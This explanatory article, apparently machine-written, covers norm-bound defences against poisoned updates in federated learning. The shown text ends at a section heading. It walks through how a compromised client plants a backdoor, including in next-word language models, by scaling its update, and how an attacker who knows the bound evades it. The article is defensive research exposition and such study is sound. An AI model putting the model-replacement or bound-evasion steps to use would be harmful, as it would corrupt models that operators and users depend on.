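# Norm bounds against poisoned updates in federated learning, and what hiding the bound achieves

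## How federated learning works and why a poisoned update tends to be large

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A server sends the current model to a group of clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the change it made, called an update. The server averages the updates into the shared global model and sends the result out again. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit-risk prediction.

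Because the data never leaves the clients, the server cannot check how a client arrived at its update. An attacker who controls a client can therefore plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave as the attacker chooses on certain inputs and normally on all others. One defence that takes little computation is a norm bound. The server treats each update as a vector, measures its length, and discards or shrinks any update longer than a set limit. The defence relies on averaging. If the server averages a hundred updates, each has a hundredth of the weight, so an attacker with a single client must send a very large update to have a large effect.

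### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, the standard procedure for federated learning. Each round has four steps.

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the global model, whose parameters form one long vector wₜ.
2. Each chosen client starts from wₜ and makes several passes of gradient descent over its own examples, which gives it a local model.
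3. The client subtracts wₜ from its local model. The difference is its update, Δₖ for client k.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the global model.

In symbols:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · Σₖ pₖ Δₖ

Here pₖ is client k's share of all the training examples that the round's clients hold, so the shares add up to 1. The server learning rate η sets how far the server moves the model along the average update. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* that the formula reduces to the original algorithm when η = 1. In the original, clients return whole models instead of updates, and the server averages them, which gives the same result.

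Whether averaging neural networks works can depend on where their training starts. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate small datasets. The average of the two was far worse than either when they started from different random parameters, but better than both when they started from the same ones. Federated averaging therefore gives every client in a round the same starting model, and a norm filter measures how far each client's model moves from it.

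Only a small fraction of the clients take part in each round. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that realistic mobile deployments have ten million clients or more, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 of them in each round.

### Why honest updates differ

Clients seldom hold random samples of the same data, so honest updates differ from one another and an odd one is harder to spot. Each phone reflects its owner's habits, and some people use an app far more than others. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). On standard benchmark datasets, *FedZMG* (2026) reports one client with 48 percent of its 100 examples in a single class and another client of the same size with no class above 10 percent. On a handwriting dataset, the number of examples per client averaged 236, with a standard deviation of 92.

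Clients with different data produce different updates, an effect that Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call client drift in *SCAFFOLD*. All clients start a round from the same model, but local training moves each one toward the model that best fits its own data, which can be far from the other clients' optima and from the best shared model. Taking several local steps per round moves the clients further apart. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the drift persists even when every client takes part and computes its gradients on all of its data, so it is not sampling noise.

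The norms of honest updates also vary. Zhang and colleagues plotted them for two image models on two datasets and found them more tightly bunched when the data were IID than when they were not. ResNet-18, a deeper network with skip connections, gave more uniform norms than the older AlexNet. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, note that norms also depend on the loss function, the amount of data on each device and the client's learning rate, and can change during training. Across six tasks, the fixed limits they tested ranged from 0.22–0.95 for one handwriting task to 16–135 for a logistic-regression task on Stack Overflow data. An update of norm 10 would be enormous in the handwriting task but unremarkable in the Stack Overflow task. A norm can therefore be judged large or small only by comparison with honest norms from the same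 task, model and stage of training.

Unusual honest clients are a persistent problem for any defence that looks for outliers. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) ran 100 rounds on an image classifier that had already reached 91 percent accuracy. At least once, 28 of the 100 honest clients submitted a local model that scored 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes. More recent detectors, which examine more than the norm, still have this problem. In the experiments of *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), five groups of client data made up 6.5 percent of honest appearances but 33.2 percent of wrongful rejections. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha and Cordeiro (2026) report that the nearest competitor to their own defence wrongly flagged 31 to 32 percent of honest clients under non-IID data.

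### Poisoned data, poisoned updates and backdoors

Attackers differ in how much of a client they control. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples, for instance by changing their labels, and the client's normal software computes an update from them. In model poisoning, also called update poisoning, the attacker controls the software and can send any vector. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training example can produce any other value, but an attacker who writes the update directly can enter any number.

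This freedom makes model poisoning a stronger attack than data poisoning, as *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also notes. Poisoned data can affect the global model only through ordinary training, and the resulting update is then averaged with the others. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites quantitative evidence that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until it has little effect, and *XFED* (2026) describes data poisoning as only minimally effective at lowering the global model's accuracy.

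Model poisoning is harder, however, because the attacker has to break into the device and keep control of it. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that in large phone deployments, up to about 0.1 percent of clients could realistically be compromised for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning. At 0.01 percent, a server that draws 100 clients at random each round would pick a compromised one in about one round out of a hundred. An attacker selected so rarely has a strong incentive to have as much effect as possible in a single round.

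Attackers also differ in their goals. Untargeted attacks lower the model's overall accuracy. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), they work but usually require control of a large percentage of the clients. Targeted attacks, which include backdoor attacks, aim to cause errors on particular inputs. The inputs that trigger a backdoor may carry an artificial mark, such as a pattern of pixels, or share a natural feature. In a well-known example that uses a natural feature, a classifier labels cars with racing stripes as birds but labels all other cars correctly.

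Sun and colleagues consider backdoors harder to detect than attacks on overall accuracy, because the server does not know which inputs to test. Shejwalkar and colleagues answer that a drop of a few points in overall accuracy can also go unnoticed for a long time, because the operator has no attack-free copy of the model for comparison. The operator cannot rely on ordinary accuracy tests to find a backdoor, because the attacker takes care to leave ordinary accuracy intact.

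Experiments on backdoors therefore report two numbers. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Backdoor accuracy, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, count only inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's target class. Otherwise, if the target class were "bird", a classifier that correctly labels birds would appear to have a partly successful backdoor.

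### Model replacement

An attacker who only trains on backdoor examples and submits the result will usually fail, because the other clients' updates outweigh the attacker's and the global model soon loses what remains of the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a way around this, which they called model replacement.

Suppose the server averages m equally weighted clients, one of them compromised. Write Δₐ for the attacker's update and H for the sum of all the honest ones. The round then gives:

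wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η/m) · (Δₐ + H)

The attacker has privately trained a backdoored model v, starting from wₜ, and wants the next global model to be v. Putting v in place of wₜ₊₁ and solving for the attacker's update gives:

Δₐ = (m/η) · (v − wₜ) − H

The attacker cannot see H. But as training converges, honest updates increasingly reflect the quirks of each client's data and tend to cancel, so H is small beside the first term and the attacker can leave it out:

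Δₐ ≈ (m/η) · (v − wₜ)

The attacker takes the change that would turn the current model into the backdoored model v and multiplies it by the number of clients averaged, divided by the server learning rate η. The server's averaging then divides by the same factor, so the new global model is close to v, differing only by the honest clients' contribution from that round. If the server weights clients by how much data they hold, the factor becomes 1/(η pₐ), where pₐ is the attacker's share of the round's data, so an attacker with a larger share needs less scaling.

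The 2018 paper writes the factor as n/η, where n is the total number of participants, not just the clients in a round. The server divides the sum of the updates by n even when only some participants took part. When η equals n/m, the factor is m, the number of clients averaged. The factor can also be larger. In the paper's image task, ten clients took part in each round, but the factor was 100 because the server applied only a tenth of their average update.

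The timing of an attack matters because of the cancellation step. Early in training, clients all learn the same common patterns, so their updates add up instead of cancelling, and H is large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the global model quickly forgot backdoors planted in the earliest rounds but kept those planted near convergence for much longer.

They tested the attack on two tasks. The first was image classification with 100 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The backdoors made the model label green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of striped walls as birds. The second was next-word prediction on posts from 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 clients per round. The backdoor made the model complete a chosen sentence opening with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In both tasks, the scaling factor was 100, one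 compromised client took part in one round, and the server averaged every update it received. Backdoor accuracy rose to almost 100 percent immediately after that round and then declined gradually, while main-task accuracy did not drop. Data poisoning alone, also by one client in one round, failed to plant the backdoor.

That result prompted much of the later work on defences, but the server was undefended and the conditions rather favoured the attacker. In the image task, the authors arranged the data so that only the attacker held pictures with the backdoor feature, so no honest client trained the model to label such pictures correctly. They acknowledge that the model forgets a backdoor faster when honest clients hold similar pictures.

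Multiplying an update by 100 also multiplies its norm, or length, by 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the updates behind several word-prediction backdoors at a scaling factor of 80 and found norms from 26.7 to 89.5. The largest came from a backdoor that made the model predict a rare word after a common opening, which required the greatest change from what the model had learned. On a handwriting task, Sun and colleagues found that 90 percent of honest updates had norms below 2 in most rounds. The two results are only loosely comparable because they come from different models, but *MARS* (2025) also describes backdoor updates as generally much longer than honest ones and notes that several defences use this difference.

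The more clients a server averages, the more an attacker has to scale up a poisoned update. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a British English model trained on 6,500 client reports per round. With equal weights and a server learning rate of 1, an attacker controlling one client would have to scale its update by a factor of 6,500 to replace that model.

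The attack's effect depends on the total change it makes to the model, whichever clients supply it, so several compromised clients in the same round can divide the scaled update among themselves. A single attacker can also make up for having no accomplices, at least in part, by injecting its update repeatedly. When Lian and colleagues let one attacker inject a scaled update four times, its backdoor accuracy came within 6.1 percentage points of what four attackers achieved.

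### A running example

The figures below are invented for illustration. The honest norms are close to those Sun and colleagues measured, and the rest are round numbers.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Clients per round, equally weighted | 100 |
| Server learning rate (η) | 1 |
| Median norm of honest updates | 1.0 |
| 95th percentile of honest norms | 2.0 |
| Distance the global model must move, in one direction, for the backdoor to work | 0.5 |

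An honest update of median norm moves the global model by 1/100, or 0.01. To move it by 0.5 in one round, a single compromised client must send an update of norm 0.5 × 100 = 50. That is 50 times the median and 25 times the 95th percentile of honest updates.

Leaving out H barely changes this estimate. If the 99 honest updates each had norm 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, their combined effect on the model would have a norm of about 0.1, and hardly any of it would lie along the attacker's chosen direction. Real honest updates do partly point the same way, because otherwise the model would never learn, but that shared part shrinks as training converges.

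The distance of 0.5 is the least certain figure in the table, since it depends on the model and on what the backdoor has to change. If the true distance were ten times smaller, the attacker's update would have norm 5, which is still 2.5 times the 95th percentile for honest updates. In either case, a server that rejects or shrinks oversized updates would catch it, and the attacker would have to spread the change over more clients or more rounds.

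## Measuring an update's norm and acting on it: rejection or clipping

A norm filter runs after the clients have sent their updates and before the server averages them. The server handles each client as follows.

1. If the client sent a whole model, subtract the global model wₜ to get the update Δ.
2. Compute the norm, ‖Δ‖ = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δ_d²), where d is the number of parameters.
3. Compare the norm with the bound S.
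4. If the norm exceeds S, either discard the update (rejection) or scale it down until its norm equals S (clipping).
5. Average what is left and add the result to the global model.

If the server measured the norm of a client's whole model without first subtracting the global model, a poisoned update would be hard to detect. Suppose the global model has norm 100 and a poisoned update of norm 50 points at right angles to it. The client's whole model then has norm √(100² + 50²), or about 112, only 12 percent more than an honest client's.

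The two rules differ only in step 4. Under rejection, an update with ‖Δ‖ ≤ S passes unchanged and any other drops out of the average. Under clipping, every update stays in the average, in the form

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, S/‖Δ‖)

The factor is 1 for an update within the bound and S/‖Δ‖ for a longer one. Clipping changes the length of an update and leaves its direction alone. With S = 2 and 100 equally weighted clients, three updates fare like this:

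| Norm of the update | Under rejection | Clipping factor | Norm after clipping | Distance the clipped update moves the global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Kept | 1 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 2.5 | Discarded | 0.8 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | Discarded | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |

The update of norm 50 is the model-replacement attack from the running example. It needed to move the model by 0.5, but after clipping it moves the model by only 0.02.

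These figures assume that the server weights all clients equally. If it instead weights them by the amount of data they report, a compromised client that claims a tenth of the round's data moves the model by 0.2 with an update of norm 2, ten times as far as with equal weights. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* that servers can hardly verify such claims and that many robust schemes therefore use an unweighted mean. If the weights do depend on reported data, the server should at least cap them.

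The server should also check that every entry is a finite number before it computes the norm. In standard floating-point arithmetic, a greater-than comparison with a "not a number" (NaN) value is always false, so the rule "discard if the norm is greater than S" accepts an update that contains NaN, and one such update is enough to corrupt the average.

### What each rule costs honest clients

In the running example, 5 percent of honest updates have norms above 2. With S = 2, rejection discards the updates of about five honest clients in every round of 100. Clipping keeps these updates but scales each down to norm 2, so an update of norm 2.5 retains 80 percent of its effect and one of norm 4 retains half.

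The choice between rejection and clipping matters most for clients whose updates always exceed the bound S, perhaps because their data are unusual. Rejection excludes them from training entirely. Clipping shortens their updates to norm S, so they still contribute, but clients with shorter updates have more relative influence on the average than they would without a bound.

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules without an attack, using CIFAR-10 images divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Clipping and plain averaging both reached 86.6 percent accuracy. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 46.9 percent. Multi-krum, which averages a larger group chosen the same way, reached 86.2 percent. Both Krum rules select updates by the distance between them and ignore the norm, so they are only a rough guide to norm-based rejection. The small loss under Multi-krum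 suggests that discarding some updates need not reduce overall accuracy much. But accuracy can fall sharply for a small group with little effect on the overall figure, and the uneven wrongful rejections described earlier give reason to expect this.

Rejection also raises the question of what to do about the client. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) points out that an honest client can exceed the bound by accident. Its protocol lets clients take part anonymously and reveals a client's identity only after a set number of confirmed faults.

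### Why the rules are equivalent against an informed attacker

Sun and colleagues argue that rejection restricts an attacker more than clipping does only if the attacker doesn't know the bound S. A clipped update still affects the model and a rejected one does not, but an informed attacker can avoid rejection by scaling the update to norm S before sending it. Under clipping, the attacker can send a longer update, and the server scales it to norm S. In both cases the attacker can add any vector of norm up to S to the round's total. Sun and colleagues therefore assume the attacker knows the bound and study only clipping.

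The argument covers only the attacker's side. Honest clients whose updates exceed S lose all their influence under rejection and part of it under clipping. Rejecting them can also help the attacker. If the server divides by the number of updates it accepted, rejecting five honest clients raises the attacker's weight negligibly, from 1/100 to 1/95. With S at the honest median of 1.0, the server would reject about half the honest clients and the attacker's weight would roughly double. Dividing by the original number of clients avoids this but makes the model's step smaller in each round.

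Hiding the bound S can hinder an attacker more under rejection than under clipping. If the attacker guesses too high and sends an update whose norm exceeds S, a server that rejects will discard it, while a server that clips will scale it down to exactly S, the largest norm allowed.

### Which norm, and over which parameters

The L2 norm used so far limits how far an update can move the model in total. The main alternative is the L∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any single entry. For a model with a million parameters, the two allow very different updates:

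- An L2 bound of 2 lets an attacker change one parameter by 2, or all million by 0.002 each.
- An L∞ bound of 0.01 prevents the large change to one parameter, but lets the attacker change all million by 0.01 each. That update has an L2 norm of 10.

An L∞ bound of B allows an L2 norm of up to B·√d. To guarantee an L2 norm of at most 2 here, the server would have to set B to 0.002, and any honest update with a single larger entry would then violate the bound. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) write that research on robustness often uses L2 bounds because they let an update change some parameters much more than others. A server can also enforce both bounds, as Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) do in *Armadillo*.

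The server can also bound the norm of the whole update or of each layer's update separately. With a bound of 2 on the whole update, an attacker can put all of that norm into one layer, such as the last, which turns the network's internal features into class labels. If four layers each have a bound of 1, the total norm can still reach √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2, but no layer's update can have a norm above 1.

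With layer bounds, the operator has to choose several bounds instead of one, and a larger share of honest updates will exceed at least one of them. If each of four layer bounds independently flagged 5 percent of honest updates, about 19 percent would exceed at least one bound, and rejecting them all would be a heavy loss. Under clipping, the server shrinks only the layers that exceed their bounds, which changes the update's direction as well as its length. A whole-model L2 bound is the simpler starting point, and layer bounds make sense where the operator has measured the norms of honest updates for each layer.

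### When the server cannot see the updates

All of this assumes that the server can read each update. Many deployments prevent that because an update can reveal the client's training data. Under secure aggregation, clients hide their updates with random masks that cancel in the sum. In the simplest version, two clients agree on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random, but the server still gets the correct total.

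The server can then neither measure a norm nor clip an update. It can ask clients to clip their own updates, but a compromised client can ignore the request. The server therefore also requires a zero-knowledge proof, which is cryptographic data that shows the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the encrypted update has a norm below S. Honest clients clip their updates to a bound they have been told, and the server rejects any client without a valid proof.

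Sun and colleagues listed efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem in 2019. RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, is a full solution for the usual case of a single server. One round works like this:

1. **Preparation.** The server announces S. The client clips its update and rounds each entry to a small integer of, for example, 8 bits.
2. **Commitment.** For each entry w the client takes a secret random number r and sends two values, g^w · h^r and g^r. Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from g^r to r. The random r hides w, and the client cannot later pretend to have committed to a different w. The numbers r also serve as the masks for secure aggregation.
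3. **Range proof.** The client proves that every committed entry lies in the permitted range. RoFL uses a proof system called Bulletproofs, which relies on the fact that any number with k binary digits lies between 0 and 2^k − 1. The client proves that it knows k digits, each 0 or 1, that make up the committed number, and keeps the digits secret.
4. **Sum of squares.** For an L2 bound the client also commits to the square of each entry and proves that each one really is the square. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them, so the server can combine these into a commitment to the squared norm. The client then proves that this total is below S².
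5. **Verification and summing.** The server checks the proofs, discards any update that fails and flags its sender. It multiplies the remaining commitments, removes the combined mask and is left with g raised to the sum of the updates. Each entry of the sum is small enough for the server to recover it from g^sum.

An L2 proof needs a range check on each entry as well as a check on the sum of squares, because the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number q. If q were 101, for example, an update with entries 10 and 1 would have a squared norm of 100 + 1 = 101, which would wrap around to 0 and pass any test for a small total. Limiting each entry to the range that S allows rules out the 10. No entry can be larger than the norm of the whole update, so the extra check doesn't restrict honest clients any further.

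The proofs establish an update's length but not its effect, and Mishra and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful updates within the bound from what their protocol covers. The proofs also do not stop a compromised client from disrupting a round. If clients use inconsistent masks, RoFL's server detects the error in the total, abandons the round and starts again with other clients. Ma and colleagues class RoFL among the protocols that have to abort when they detect cheating, so an attacker who cannot plant a backdoor may still be able to delay training.

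### What RoFL's proofs cost

For an update with 262,000 parameters, creating the L2 proof took 157 seconds on a machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. The server took 19 to 20 seconds to verify each client's proof. Each client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the unprotected update. An L∞ proof took about as long to create but needed only 51 megabytes, since the client need not commit to the squares.

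Lycklama and colleagues sped up the L∞ check by testing only a random sample of entries. The server chooses the sample after the client has committed to its update, so the client can't alter the entries that will be examined. The researchers assumed that a successful attack must push at least 0.5 percent of the entries over the bound, in which case a sample of about 3,700 of the 262,000 entries misses the violation less than once in a hundred million times. Sampling cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. It gives little protection against an attacker who changes only a few entries by a large amount, a case the researchers acknowledge but consider very hard to exploit.

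Sampling does not work for L2 proofs, because one unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around. For those proofs, training in a random subspace with fewer dimensions reduced the number of entries in the update itself. The table gives the time in seconds for a full training round with 48 clients.

| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | L2 proof | L2, smaller update | L∞ proof | L∞, sampled |
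|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 26 | 122 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 273,000 | 21 | 2,250* | 208 | 2,216* | 131 |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 | 5,623* | not reported | 5,386* | 1,114 |

*Extrapolated by the authors.

The full L2 proof lengthens a CIFAR-10 round from 21 seconds to more than half an hour. Using the smaller update reduces this to three and a half minutes but lowers accuracy from 86 percent to 82. Training the Shakespeare model takes so long that sampled L∞ proofs add only about a quarter to the round time. The relative increase in round time therefore depends on how much computation a model needs per parameter, as well as on its size.

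### Protocols from 2025 and 2026

Armadillo, also built for a single server, proves the L2 bound in a different way. By a classical theorem, every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. The client finds four integers that satisfy

S² = ‖Δ‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

and proves the equation without revealing any term on the right. With S = 4 and a squared norm of 9, the remainder is 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. If the squared norm were above 16, the remainder would be negative and no four squares could supply it. As in RoFL, a further check prevents wrap-around.

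The L2 proof needs only four extra numbers for the whole update, whereas Armadillo's L∞ proof needs three for every entry. The L2 proof is therefore faster, although L2 proofs are usually slower than L∞ proofs. At about 16,000 entries, the L2 proof took 2.06 seconds on one thread of an Apple M4, and the L∞ proof took 5.83 seconds. Including the other proofs the protocol requires, a client took about 15 seconds and sent 660 kilobytes.

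Armadillo also removes cheating clients and completes the sum, whereas RoFL may have to abort. It needs three exchanges between server and clients, while ACORN-robust, the earlier protocol with the same guarantee, needs 9 to 13. The server has to wait for slow phones in each exchange. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo finished in 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds. Ma and colleagues tested only small models and consider large language models out of scope.

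The check is far more efficient with two servers. The client splits each entry into two random-looking shares, such as 1,000 and −993 for an entry of 7, and sends one to each server. Neither server learns the entry, but together they can test the norm. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) verifies an exact L2 bound this way and adds only a few percent to communication for long updates, where earlier methods multiplied it by 16 to 32. VeilFL adds its anonymous accountability to PINE, which takes the client another 2.11 milliseconds per submission.

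*TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) gives nearly all the work to one server and sends the other only a short key from each client. In their tests on updates of about 262,000 entries, it was 93 times as fast as Prio, the standard two-server system, and 17.5 times as fast as Prio's successor, Elsa. All these schemes protect the updates only while the two servers do not collude. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit running the second server.

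Some multi-server protocols apply the filter to hidden data, so no client has to prove anything about its update's norm. In *SLVR* (2025), several parties jointly compute all the norms in encrypted form and compare each with a multiple of their median. *PRoVeFL* (2026) supports norm clipping as well as more elaborate rules such as Krum, and keeps updates private as long as one server is honest. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues report that it runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and 10 times faster than Elsa.

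More elaborate filters can still be very slow to run privately. According to Zhang, Fang and colleagues, a private version of FLAME, a defence that compares every pair of updates, took 14,840 seconds of server time for one round with 32 clients and a ResNet-18 model. A norm bound applies to each update separately, so it avoids those comparisons.

A norm proof can fail if its cryptography is flawed. In March 2026, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou reported that LZKSA, a recent proof system designed for secure aggregation, is neither sound nor zero-knowledge. A client could therefore pass the check with an oversized update, and the proof could leak information about an honest update. In August, *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) still relied on LZKSA to enforce its L2 and L∞ bounds.

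## Choosing the bound

A norm bound restricts honest clients as well as attackers. A scaled-up poisoned update keeps much of its effect if S is too high, but a very low S shortens honest updates so much that the global model learns slowly. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that an effective bound lies close to the size of honest updates, but the operator doesn't know that size in advance, and it usually shrinks as training converges.

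Lian and colleagues trained six combinations of dataset and model for 300 rounds without an attack and took the median norm of all updates for each. The medians ranged from 0.144, for a small fully connected network on MNIST digits, to 6.316, for the larger VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 photographs. With a 44-fold difference, a bound copied from a published experiment will probably be wrong for another system.

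### The trade-off in the running example

In the running example, honest norms have a median of 1.0 and a 95th percentile of 2.0. The table below is based on the assumption that they follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. "Honest length lost" is the fall in the summed norms of the honest updates. The server weights all 100 clients equally and divides by 100 even if it rejects some updates.

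| Bound S | Honest updates above S | Honest length lost, clipping | Honest length lost, rejection | Largest push by one attacker per round | Share of the 0.5 the backdoor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21% | 66% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 6% | 29% | 0.015 | 3% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 11% | 0.02 | 4% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | none | none | 0.05 | 10% |

All four bounds stop a single client from replacing the model in one round. Lowering S from 5 to 2 cuts the attacker's push by 60 percent and has very little effect on honest clients. Lowering it from 2 to 1 halves the push, but clipping then removes a fifth of the length of honest updates, and rejection removes two thirds. A server that clips can reasonably use a value between 1 and 2, while a server that rejects loses much of the honest clients' contribution if it sets S much below 2. An attacker can work through the same trade-off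 to guess where S lies.

Shortening updates does not necessarily reduce accuracy, because the operator can compensate by raising the server learning rate η. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* reports that accuracy is fairly insensitive to the bound, especially when engineers tune the bound and η together. Raising η helps main-task accuracy but removes some of the protection. An attacker's largest push is η · S/100 here, so halving S and doubling η leaves it unchanged.

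### A fixed value

The simplest method is to choose one bound before training and keep it. The server then doesn't need to observe any norms during training, which suits secure aggregation. Compromised clients cannot change the bound during training, and they can influence it beforehand only if they take part in the trial run the operator uses to choose it.

Sun and colleagues ran an early test of a range of fixed bounds in 2019. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each, and treated each person as a client. The server drew 30 clients per round to train a five-layer convolutional network. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model classify 7s written by selected people as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the same 7s. The attacker trained its update to fit within the bound.

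Sun and colleagues tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10, while the 90th percentile of the norms of honest updates was mostly below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. In a round of 30 equally weighted clients, the three bounds let one attacker move the model by at most 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33. An operator using this result should therefore consider the bound divided by the number of clients, not the bound alone. The tests covered one dataset, one model and one kind of attack, and the researchers left the question of how to choose the bound open.

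In the 2023 version of the RoFL paper, Lycklama and colleagues tested fixed bounds on two tasks. For handwritten digits, they kept the 3,383 clients and 30 per round but switched the network to LeNet5. For CIFAR-10, they divided the images unevenly among 100 clients, drew 40 per round and trained a ResNet-20. The backdoors made the model read 7s as 1s or label green cars as birds. One attacker took part in every round and used Anticipate, an attack that designs updates by simulating future training rounds.

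| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor accuracy without a bound | above 95% | above 80% |
| Bound that was too loose | 10 | 30 |
| Bound that stopped the attack with hardly any loss of main-task accuracy | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Bound so tight that training slowed | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Range of a bound set at 1.5 times the median norm | 0.24–0.86 | 1.96–2.81 |

At the tight bounds, honest clients had to shorten their updates considerably, and the model took longer to converge. The tight and loose bounds differ by a factor of 100 for the digits and 30 for CIFAR-10. This leaves the operator some room for error, though less than these factors suggest, because Sun and colleagues' attack already succeeded on the digits at a bound of 5.

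The main weakness of a fixed bound is that it loosens as honest norms shrink. Suppose the honest norms in the running example halve late in training while S stays at 2. The filter then affects about one honest update in 2,000, down from one in 20. The attacker can still move the model by 0.02, but a typical honest client now moves it by only 0.005, so the attacker has four times a typical client's influence, up from twice.

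Guo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, identify this as the main reason fixed norm clipping fails against several cooperating attackers. They instead adjust the bound during training, and report attack success rates 84 percent lower on average than under existing defences across four non-IID datasets.

The best fixed value also depends on the attack. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes tests with 15 clients on unevenly divided MNIST data, in which the server clipped gradients before applying a more elaborate robust aggregation rule. The best bound changed with the type of attack, the number of attackers and how unevenly the data were divided. With very uneven data, a bound of 2 worked best and a bound of 20 did worse. These attacks targeted overall accuracy and did not plant backdoors, but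 the same difficulty applies to backdoors because an operator does not know which attack to expect or how many clients an attacker controls.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that one adaptive attacker, who scales each poisoned update to exactly the bound, defeated norm bounding at every bound that still allowed useful training. A bound low enough to stop the attack greatly reduced main-task accuracy. This conflicts with the RoFL results, so whether any usable bound exists probably depends on the attack and the backdoor as well as on S.

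### A quantile of the observed norms

A quantile bound follows the honest norms as they change. For a target share p, the server sets S to the smallest value that at least a share p of the round's norms do not exceed:

S = min { t : share of norms ≤ t is at least p }

The bound can be set at the p-quantile of the update norms. With p = 0.5 it is the median, and with p = 0.95 the filter affects the largest 5 percent of updates. The operator chooses a share of clients to restrict, which is easier to reuse across tasks than a norm.

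A server that can read every update simply sorts the norms. Andrew and colleagues devised a method for servers that should learn as little as possible about each client:

1. The server sends out the current bound S with the global model.
2. Each client returns its update and one bit, which is 1 if the update's norm is at most S and 0 if it is larger.
3. The server averages the bits, which gives the share b of clients within the bound. It adds random noise to this average because the bits could reveal something about individual clients.
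4. The server adjusts the bound for the next round: S ← S · exp(−λ(b − p)).

The step size λ controls how fast the bound moves. With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, if 80 percent of clients are within the bound, the server multiplies the bound S by exp(−0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.94. The bound keeps falling until half the clients exceed it.

Andrew and colleagues designed the quantile method for differential privacy, in which the server clips updates and adds noise in proportion to the bound. Google used it for Gboard with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.2. The Gboard paper reports that the German next-word model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. A large starting bound means more noise, which can overwhelm early training. The engineers started the British English model with a small bound. Its accuracy lagged at first but caught up, and the estimated bound settled. They could then fix the bound at 5, so they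 used the quantile method only to find a suitable value.

A quantile bound can also bias training permanently, because it restricts the same share of clients throughout training. Suppose a model has one parameter and ten clients. Nine clients send updates that lower the parameter by 1, and the tenth sends one that raises it by 9. The updates add up to zero, so the model is already at its best average value. But the 90th percentile of the norms is 1, so clipping cuts the tenth client's update from 9 to 1. The total becomes −8, and the model moves away from its best value.

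*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example of lasting bias in gradient descent with quantile clipping and shows that varying the quantile over time can control it. In federated learning, this bias reduces the influence of clients whose data consistently produce large updates. An operator who uses a quantile bound should therefore check accuracy for unusual groups of clients as well as overall.

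### How far compromised clients can shift a quantile

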